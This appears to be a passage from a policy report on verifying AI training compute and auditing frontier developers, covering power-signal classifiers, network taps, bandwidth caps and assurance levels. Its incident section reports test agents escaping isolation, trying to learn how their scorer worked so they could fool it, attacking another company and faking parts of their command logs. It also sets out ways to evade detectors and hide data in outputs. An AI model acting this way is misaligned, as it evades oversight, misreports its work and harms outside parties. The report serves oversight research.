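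During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly dips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes this dip as the feature that most distinguishes training. In large clusters, thousands of chips also calculate together and then exchange results together, about once a second, which makes the whole building's power draw rise and fall.

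### Why total energy is not enough

A power meter can give only a rough count of operations, because the energy used per operation varies widely. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the values of the numbers.

Their worst-case bound on hidden work, 116% of the machine's capacity, follows from a short calculation. Suppose declared work in a 16-bit format takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity. Each declared operation costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and the verifier has to allow for the higher figure. A cheat who pays only the lower one can spend the difference on hidden work. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds a little more. A hidden operation can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, but the hidden work also has to fit into the time left over,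 where an 8-bit format lets it run twice as fast. As a share of capacity, it is therefore at most the smaller of

(1.09 × *h* + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 and 2 × (1 − *h*).

The two limits meet when *h* is about 42%, and both then come to about 1.16.

Re-running the declared work to measure its actual energy use would reduce the bound to about 34%, but only if the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed. Otherwise the bound would stay near 100%, and no method of checking clock speed is ready for use.

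An energy total also leaves out when the chip drew power, and that timing distinguishes training from inference. A verifier with a power sensor can therefore learn more about what kind of work the chip ran than about how much.

### Sensors inside and outside the chip

NVIDIA's chips already report power draw, temperature, memory use and six other readings. Rahman and Tajdari sampled these once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of GPU, and fitted a classifier to labelled examples. It identified 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work as training. They then acted as both attacker and defender for five rounds, testing the classifier on kinds of disguised training it had not been fitted to. Detection stayed high against most disguises, but fell to between 43% and 87% against those designed with full knowledge of the previous round's classifier.

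A false-alarm rate of 3.1% is a serious problem when violations are rare. If 1,000 out of 100,000 chips were secretly training, testing every chip once would correctly flag about 989 chips and wrongly flag about 3,030, so about three-quarters of the flags would be false.

A more basic problem is that software under the operator's control reads the counters, so the operator could invent readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if chips gain a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed transmission and protection for the monitoring program.

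A verifier can avoid this by using its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data. They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time after being trained on examples of the others.

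The remaining disguise mixed short bursts of training into long stretches of inference, and was detected only 48–88% of the time. An extra test for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed that test after seeing the disguise succeed, so the 98% is weaker evidence about untried disguises.

One meter on a large data centre's power supply could cover every chip, which would avoid the work of fitting a probe to each one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and wrote software to follow the rhythm of training as it drifts. The software needed only two readings a second, and in five-minute samples it found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

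The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples. Over a whole day, the software still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, disguised training also needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. These results are encouraging, but all the power traces came from a model of a data centre. Other equipment with a similar rhythm of power use could set off the detector, and enough energy storage between the chips and the meter would erase the signal.

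### Comparing chips with a recording of permitted work

A classifier that learns from examples of training may miss training that is disguised in a way none of the examples were. The alternative is to record the developer's declared work and flag anything that looks different. Scher and Thiergart describe this approach, and Tom Kimpson tested it in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026).

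The test used one H200 GPU and one language model with 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times smaller than the model in the example run. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current over 62 runs. The permitted activities were reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle.

1. Cut the recording into five-second windows, and describe each with 25 numbers, such as how much of the variation in current falls in each frequency band.
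2. Fit a model to windows of permitted work only, so that it can score how unusual a new window is.
3. Set the threshold with a separate recording of permitted work, at the score that 5% of its windows exceed.
4. Watch the chip continuously, using overlapping windows that start one second apart. Raise an alarm when three out of five windows in a row exceed the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 training episodes that Kimpson had hidden among inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

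These results are less general than they look. All 188 episodes used the same disguise, in which training alternated with inference, and 47 of them began while an alarm was already on. The 99.9% comes mostly from recordings that Kimpson used while developing the method. None of the disguises adapted to the detector, and they did not include the one that had been hardest for earlier classifiers. The margin was also thin, since the best-hidden run's score fell as low as 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629.

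An alarm from this check means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not prove a violation.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The check depends on two recordings of permitted work, one to fit the model and one to set the threshold. Kimpson calls these recordings the reference and shows that mistakes in them can have very different effects. If inspectors leave some kind of permitted work out of both recordings, the monitor raises alarms whenever the chip does that work. When idle time was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. This makes the monitor useless, but the alarms at least show inspectors that something is wrong.

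They would have no such warning if only the second recording included idle time. In that test, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working.

An operator who trains during the recording can cause the same silent failure. Adding 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to the 28 minutes of permitted work used to set the threshold completely hid one of the disguised runs. Training during the first recording is also dangerous, because the model learns to treat it as normal. When training made up 7% of that recording, the monitor flagged no part of a later full fine-tuning run.

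Inspectors therefore need to control what the chip does while they record it. They should also record on several days, because a monitor whose reference came from about four minutes of one run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. And they should sometimes run known training on the chip to check that the monitor detects it. Undisguised training would have exposed the failure caused by idle time, but not the one caused by 90 seconds of training, because the monitor in the second case still flagged over 99% of undisguised training. The test therefore has to use training as hard to spot as whatever the operator might be hiding.

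All this would be a much bigger job for a commercial service that runs many models and updates them often, since each new kind of work would need another supervised recording. Classifiers fitted to examples of training have a similar problem. When Kimpson rebuilt the hardened classifier of Gargiulo and Kulp from their data and tried it on the new recordings, it flagged every window of prompt reading as training. (Differences between the two measuring set-ups may explain some of this.)

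### The burden of false alarms

One alarm every 8.8 hours is about 2.7 a day. If 100,000 devices raised alarms independently at that rate, there would be about 270,000 a day, more than any inspectorate could investigate.

But one alarm is too few to estimate the true rate well. If alarms occur at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 15 a day per device, or from 7,000 to 1.5 million a day over 100,000 devices. The alarm also came while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson monitored less than half an hour of permitted inference on the test day and had no alarms in that time, but the 95% upper bound is still 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. The false-alarm rate for busy chips, which matters most in practice, is therefore almost unknown.

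Measuring the false-alarm rate would not be very expensive. To show with 95% confidence that 100,000 devices would raise fewer than 100 false alarms a day, testers would need about 3,000 device-days without an alarm, which they could get by watching 100 chips for a month.

Pooling the signals could also reduce the burden. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, so a verifier could ignore single alarms and respond only when many chips raise them together. If each chip had 2.7 false alarms a day, each lasting ten seconds, about 30 of the 100,000 chips would be in false alarm at any moment, and the number would almost never reach 100 by chance. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would be obvious. A run on a few dozen chips would go unnoticed, which hardly matters for pre-training but might for fine-tuning.

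This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, and many would not be. A new version of a model, a software update or a cooling fault could trigger false alarms on thousands of chips at once, which would look like a large hidden run. Pooling measurements from more chips doesn't reduce errors that all the chips share. Combining different kinds of measurement, such as power and network traffic, might help if the events that disturb one don't affect the other.

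Metering a whole building is already a form of pooling. If real buildings behaved like the simulated ones, and the simulated false-alarm rate of 0.1% applied to each day of observation, a verifier watching 100 data centres would get a false alarm about once every ten days, which would be easy to manage.

### Recording a cluster's traffic

Training traffic is distinctive, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it stays on the data centre's internal network, where outsiders cannot intercept it. The verifier therefore needs taps on the operator's own cables. Baker and colleagues suggest taps that save random samples of the data entering and leaving each chip or server, so that the verifier can compare them with the declared code. The verifier might also use taps to confirm that most of a cluster's memory holds particular data at a given time, which would leave less memory for undeclared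 work.

The June 2026 design by Cankaya and colleagues instead places its device at the boundary of the data centre. The device is meant to keep the results of undeclared work inside the building, so it must prevent the operator from hiding messages in permitted traffic. It processes outgoing packets in three steps.

1. It overwrites the parts of the packet's header that the sender could choose freely, using random numbers. Each side commits to its own numbers before seeing the other's, and the device combines them, so neither side controls the result.
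2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information that their timing could carry.
3. It hashes their contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

Passive splitters in the optical fibre give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends out. Each side can therefore check the other's work without trusting a processor that the other might have tampered with.

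Nobody has built the device, so the current results are estimates. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second of a typical link. Other groups have processed traffic at the higher speed with specialised hardware.

The biggest leak they found is in the model's answers. A verifier who re-runs the model to check an answer has to tolerate small numerical differences, and an operator could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. If 200,000 chips each generated 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would reach 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would remove most of this leak.

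Even a perfect version of the device would not directly prevent hidden work inside the building. A short result might still get out, and the design does not limit hidden messages coming in. Someone else has to guard the site against radio links and other secret connections, re-run the sampled records and decide whether the declared work was allowed.

### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

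A verifier could make large-scale training impractical instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into pods, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Pods of around a hundred chips might be small enough, since large training runs use thousands. A physical switch could allow either 400 gigabits or 1 megabit a second, and an inspector could see which setting was in use. The goal is to make large-scale training about 100 times slower while leaving enough bandwidth for a model's input and output text.

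In the example run, pods that each trained a full copy of the model would have to share updates to 400 billion weights, or about 800 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. At 1 megabit a second, sending one set of updates would take 74 days.

However, a limit of 1 megabit a second may be too low for a busy pod. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and that sending each token takes about 200 bytes. At those rates, a hundred chips would need 320 megabits a second. A pod with that much bandwidth could send a set of updates in about five and a half hours. Ordinary training shares updates every few seconds, so even this looser limit would stop it. Training methods that share updates rarely, or compress them heavily, would be much less affected.

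Fixed pods are also inconvenient for the operator, who cannot easily move chips from inference to approved training when demand changes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a more flexible version, with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on their total bandwidth. Neither version prevents training inside a pod. A hundred H100s at 40% utilisation could fine-tune the example model on about 1.4 billion tokens a day, enough to change its behaviour.

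### Coarse evidence and detailed rules

Coarse totals cannot support rules about what a model is or does. Two runs could use the same chips for the same time and draw the same power while one trains on harmless text and the other on pathogen sequences. Even a perfect classifier would label both as training. A power sensor also cannot show whether the model serving customers still has its safeguards. To enforce such rules, a verifier needs access to the model or its data, or a trusted facility that can re-run the work.

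Chips that only do inference can still contribute to a training run. In reinforcement learning, some chips can generate the model's attempts, which is inference, while others update the weights. A test for training would not flag a data centre that only generated attempts, even though it did much of the computing for the run. It would also miss one that generated synthetic data to train a model at another site. Traffic records could help reveal both cases, because the attempts or data have to leave the building before they can be used for training elsewhere.

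Monitoring could start with simple telemetry because it is already available. Rahman and Tajdari note that the counters exist on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation, add no measurable load and reveal neither the weights nor the training data. Publicly funded computing centres could begin publishing their readings alongside records of what each job actually was. Researchers badly need this kind of data, since the best test of permitted-work monitoring used one GPU and the building-level study used none. But the volunteers would be operators that nobody suspects, and a government might settle for a voluntary scheme instead of one that could detect cheating.

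Both sides have a point, and they mostly address different rules. Telemetry could help a domestic regulator check a claim that certain chips did no large-scale training, and choose which chips to examine more closely. A company that forged its readings would have to keep them consistent with its electricity bills and its customers' records. A rival state would face fewer of these obstacles, so counters are weak evidence between states until chips can protect them from tampering. In either case, a certificate based only on telemetry should state exactly which activity the verifier found no sign of, and on which chips.

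## Certifying a developer

Even if the developer of the example run has a valid certificate for it and a ledger that accounts for all 100,000 of its chips, a thief could copy the weights, an employee could switch off a safety monitor, or a model in internal use could attack another company's computers. These risks depend on how the organisation works, and the record of a training run would not reveal them.

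### Risks that belong to the organisation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole company. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but draws the wrong conclusion about the rest.

A developer keeps many models at once, including half-trained checkpoints, research prototypes and versions for particular customers, so an auditor might find the public product well controlled and miss an internal tool with far wider permissions. The same weights become riskier if the developer connects them to a new tool or loosens a filter, and models that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. A company may also guard its public service well but leave the servers that store its weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least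 two frontier AI companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point to duties that don't depend on any model's properties, such as protecting secret algorithms and watching for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems. If someone steals a more efficient training method, a rival can use it to train a comparable model with less compute. The victim's records of its training runs would still be accurate, and the rival's might be too, so checking them might not reveal the theft.

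Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance together. Hardware records can reveal a model that the company uses internally but has not announced. Knowing who makes decisions at the company, and how, helps auditors judge how far to trust its documents. For example, a safety report deserves less weight if its writer's bonus depended on releasing the model.

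### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out tasks. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents escaped by exploiting the internal service that supplied them with software packages.

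OpenAI also invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

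OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages in the package service, and some used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
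- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the messages.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

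### What each kind of check could have caught

| Event | Run certificate | Developer audit | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet | Only if it covers behaviour during training | Likely, if auditors sampled training records | Yes, if it covered training runs |
| 27 June: staff let the test continue after an alert | No | Could have found that the rules for escalating alerts were weak | Raised the alert |
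| 8–13 July: agents reach the internet and attack Hugging Face | No | Unlikely to have been in time | Yes, according to OpenAI, with its current system |
| 29 July: OpenAI finds one more checkpoint from a model family it was shutting down | No | Yes, if auditors compared the list of models with compute use | Yes, if it covered every running model |

A run certificate would have done little, because an evaluation does not change a model's weights and so is not a training run. A size limit would not have singled out the model mainly responsible. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Compute accounting would not have helped either, because the chips were doing declared work.

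However, the training runs contained warning signs. When OpenAI later reviewed its records, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had both increased over the runs that produced the research model. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, which reinforced it. A certifier might have noticed this by sampling the model's behaviour during training, but would have missed it by checking only the data, the code and the number of operations.

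An audit of OpenAI in early June could have found several weaknesses. Many research workloads shared one password-like credential. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' step-by-step reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. OpenAI has since begun to write rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which suggests that it had no clear rules in June. The exact day of the audit would not have mattered for finding these problems, but an auditor probably would not have found the unknown software flaws that the agents exploited.

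Monitoring was the check most likely to detect the attack itself, and it raised alerts in time. The greater failure was in how people responded. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system with this incident in mind, and one detection doesn't show how many false alarms the system raises. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

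OpenAI adds that the safeguards in its customer products would have flagged the agents' actions. That offers little reassurance about future tests of the same kind, which are meant to measure what a model can do without those safeguards.

### Setting the scope and getting access

An audit begins with claims that auditors can test, which rules out vague ones such as "We take safety seriously." A testable claim, based on the rules OpenAI introduced after the incident, would be "When a serious alert arrives, staff pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false."

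Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditors and the company sign a contract setting out the audit's scope and each side's responsibilities. The auditors would choose their questions and the criteria for passing before seeing any results, but could widen the inquiry if they found something unexpected. Besides checking the company's claims, they would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

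An audit's value can depend on its scope. METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of them added by OpenAI. According to Redwood, which also published the findings, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did but little evidence of whether OpenAI could stop it from happening again, which a certificate would need to show. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants later investigations to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and test whether the fixes work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

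Auditors also need access to systems and records. With black-box access, they can only send a model inputs and look at its outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about how the model works, and white-box access includes the weights and everything else inside it. Auditors may need incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and versions of the model without safeguards. To protect the company's secrets, they could work at its offices on monitored computers, with each auditor seeing only part of the material. But the company shouldn't be able to watch their tests, because it could then train its models to pass them.

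An investigation's findings can depend on who selects the records. For their first two visits, the METR and Redwood investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

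The same method would work for a developer's compute. Auditors could pick blocks of chip-hours at random from the ledger and ask which model was running, who had approved the work and whether monitoring was on. If they learned of a model that wasn't in the company's inventory, they would know the inventory was incomplete. Brundage and colleagues note that a company unable to account for its compute may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditors. But they concede that compute accounting is hard, and that less intensive audits will probably have to take claims about compute on trust.

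### Testing whether the controls work

A written rule doesn't show that staff follow it. To test the 30-minute rule, auditors could pick 25 serious alerts from the past year at random and reconstruct what happened after each. The sample would have a 93% chance of including at least one violation if staff had broken the rule in 10% of cases, but only a 22% chance if they had broken it in 1%.

Drills can help test how a developer responds to rare failures. An auditor could arrange for a harmless test agent to behave suspiciously, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long they take to pause it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, say this kind of realism is the main advantage of auditing a company's systems, because the audit tests whether controls work in live operation.

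The company should be able to correct factual errors in the auditors' draft and respond to its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose including those responses in the record where appropriate, so readers can see what the company disputed. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion. The full report could go to the board, and in some cases to the regulator, while the public gets a summary.

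The METR investigation shows why these terms matter. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR reports that the text notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgements during editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

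A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents. That seems right for certification as well, because a developer that can end the auditors' access has some influence over what they write.

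### When the certificate should expire

Findings about a company go out of date at different speeds. According to Gomez and colleagues, those about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Those about logging and access controls last longer, and those about who holds authority last longer still. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a one-year certificate would span about three releases.

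Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing governance once or twice a year, holding extra reviews after events such as a large training run or a serious incident, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically. The certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be suspended or downgraded until someone reviewed the change.

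Nobody has yet agreed on how big a change must be to trigger a review, and small updates cause the same difficulty here as they do for run certificates. If only public releases triggered a review, the research model behind the July attack would have been exempt, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Giving a model access to tools internally should therefore also trigger a review.

### Four levels of assurance

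Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how strong a conclusion an audit can support. The table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still assumes | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, and some internal information about it | The company's statements are largely true | Achievable now | $300,000–$600,000 |
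| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access to key systems, safety documents, compute records and staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors | Early to mid-2026 | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
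| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Nobody has an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown way to break the cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that they tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, such as by repeating some of the company's own tests. They can detect carelessness and selective reporting, but not determined fraud. An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases, such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which the company or the state behind it may use every opportunity to cheat.

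Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most advanced. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Reaching AAL-2 mostly requires standard methods and better ways of protecting secrets, which companies and auditors can develop without new chips.

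The upper two levels depend on technology that, as discussed earlier, is not ready. AAL-3 requires compute accounting with cryptographic proof of what ran, and AAL-4 adds hardware that can authenticate its own records. The dates in the table also assume that large investments begin soon. They look optimistic given that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take three years.

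This limits what anyone can now certify about compute use. Brundage and colleagues list undisclosed training runs among the things auditors cannot detect at AAL-1 or AAL-2. Audits at these levels can provide evidence about how a developer manages the work it has declared, but they cannot support a claim that it did no forbidden training elsewhere.

The July incident also raises a problem that the levels don't fully address, because they describe deception mostly as something a company does. The models under audit can falsify records without any employee knowing. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the METR and Redwood investigators examined, agents had faked part of the record of the commands they ran. All the cases they found were small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern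 different logs, and an auditor would have to establish which ones the agents could alter.

The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the material, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits over six days on site, which is within the cost range for an entire AAL-1 audit. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR took no other payment. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and the cost of this analysis suggests that they may be too low for audits involving large numbers of agents.

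### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator is an outsider with continuing access to a company's staff, systems and records. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Evaluators who stay can learn what normal work looks like and notice when it changes.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators and committed his company to having them. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. OpenAI followed in November with the four agreements described earlier. The access the agreements give Apollo Research is closer to AAL-2 than to the white-box access in AAL-3.

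The METR investigation suggests what continuing access could add. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then twice more over the following two weeks. Each return visit substantially improved their understanding, and they received the most complete set of transcripts only for the third visit. An embedded evaluator could have asked for those transcripts without waiting for another invitation.

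An embedded evaluator who saw the alert of 27 June could also have questioned the decision to let the test continue, two weeks before the break-in. But the evaluator would have needed access to alerts from research systems as well as public products, and the right to take the matter to senior leaders or a regulator. An embedded evaluator with neither can do little more than a visiting one.

Long contact with a company can make evaluators too sympathetic to it, so they should rotate, even though each replacement will need time to learn how the company works. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers also create an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. Such a team could see sensitive material with less risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own, but an outside auditor could still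 build on the internal team's work.

### What employees know

At AAL-1, auditors interview key staff about who reports to whom. At AAL-2, they also ask people in safety, security, policy and product teams how decisions are really made, and compare the answers with the written rules. At AAL-3, auditors have access to all relevant staff, and at AAL-4 they can interview staff at short notice.

Auditors should talk to junior staff as well as executives. After the alert of 27 June, the people on duty knew that agents were using a message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance. An auditor who interviewed only those leaders could have received honest answers and still missed the problem.

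For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues also want protected channels for employees to report wrongdoing, and bounties for those who do. At AAL-4, the bounties would cover reports of theft and of compute the company has not accounted for.

If 50 employees know about a secret training run and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 92%. If only five people know, the chance falls to 23%. These figures are too optimistic because colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their decisions would not be independent, and a company would choose people it trusted for secret work. Even so, a large project is harder to hide than a small one because more people know about it.

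Employees can also be mistaken or malicious, and a bounty gives some of them a reason to lie. A useful report includes details that an inspector can check, such as the location of a cluster or the dates of a run. A report should lead to an inspection before it counts against the developer.

A lack of reports is weaker evidence than it may seem, because staff may not know how to report a problem or may doubt that the law will protect them. Interviews also can't uncover what nobody at the company knows. OpenAI's staff did not connect their agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, so they could not have told an auditor about it before then.

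### Three objections to developer certificates

Critics can object that a certificate for a management system shows only that a company has a process. Gomez and colleagues note that AI developers already hold security certifications under ISO standards and SOC 2, a common type of report on a company's data controls. These certifications increase confidence in particular technical claims, but there is little evidence that outside checks cover company-wide governance or whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI had a plan for AI safety incidents and an internal group of safety leaders to review risks. A certificate confirming only that these existed would have been accurate but would have done nothing to prevent the July attack.

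A certifier should test both how the developer's controls operate and the models themselves. Gomez and colleagues find that audits of models provide the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they also cost the most, delay releases the most and produce results that go out of date fastest. Adding audits of systems and governance costs even more, but one type of audit may catch a problem that another has missed. Even then, the certificate wouldn't prove that any model is safe, and the certifier should state this on it.

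Another objection is that a bad run may go unnoticed because of the developer's good record, since an auditor who has found no problems for several years may start to check less. For the transcript described earlier, in which 2% of the segments are false, testing 25 segments instead of 100 would cut the chance of finding a false one from 87% to 40%. A developer planning one serious violation could build a good record first.

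A regulator can limit this danger by setting a minimum number of checks for every large run, whatever the developer's history. Developers with a good record could still undergo slower reviews, such as governance reviews, less often. They should still need approval before a new run, because the next model may have capabilities they have never had to manage.

Finally, large companies can afford audits more easily. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would equal 0.1% of a $1 billion annual research budget. It would equal 0.7% of the newcomer's $150 million in spending, described earlier, and 14% of the cost of a start-up's $7 million run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Small companies would also have fewer people to answer the auditors' questions.

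Brundage and colleagues partly avoid this by recommending AAL-2 only for the most advanced developers, such as companies that have produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the best available at the time. Many start-ups would be more than a year behind, so the recommendation would not cover them. But a small company that reached the frontier cheaply would need the same audit as a large one, and making that audit shallower would leave a dangerous model with less scrutiny. Governments could instead pay part of the audit's cost or charge companies according to revenue, although a small developer would still have to take engineers away from other work.

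## Deciding who may certify

METR and Redwood Research investigated the July incident because OpenAI invited them. OpenAI could have invited someone else or nobody, and no regulator had a say in its choice. Anyone relying on a certificate needs to know who chose the certifier, who paid it and who could punish it for careless work.

There are four main candidates for the job. The table shows how each would work under current US laws and proposals.

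| Certifier | Who picks it | Who pays | Who disciplines or removes it | What its signature is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | The state assigns its own inspectors | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Elected officials and the courts | It has legal force, but the standard behind it can change with the government |
| Licensed private auditors | The developer, from those the state allows | The developer | The state, by withdrawing permission | It depends on how hard the licence is to get and how easy it is to lose |
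| Industry body under public supervision | Nobody chooses, because membership is compulsory | The industry, through a levy | The body's board, a supervising agency and the courts | It binds every member, but is only as good as the board's independence |
| Auditors hired voluntarily | The developer | The developer, or the auditor's own funders | Nobody, apart from damage to the auditor's reputation | It depends on the contract and the auditor's record |

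### A duty to undergo audits

Illinois law focuses mainly on requiring developers to undergo audits, while California law so far only restricts who may carry them out.

Illinois's governor signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first US law to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028.

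Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the governor signed it, the developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. It can see all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read that material on site without taking copies.

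The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency-management agency and attorney general.

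Illinois does not license auditors, and no official has to approve the one a developer chooses. The act's penalties apply only to developers, so any case against an auditor who signs a careless report would have to rest on another law. State officials can request the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted version.

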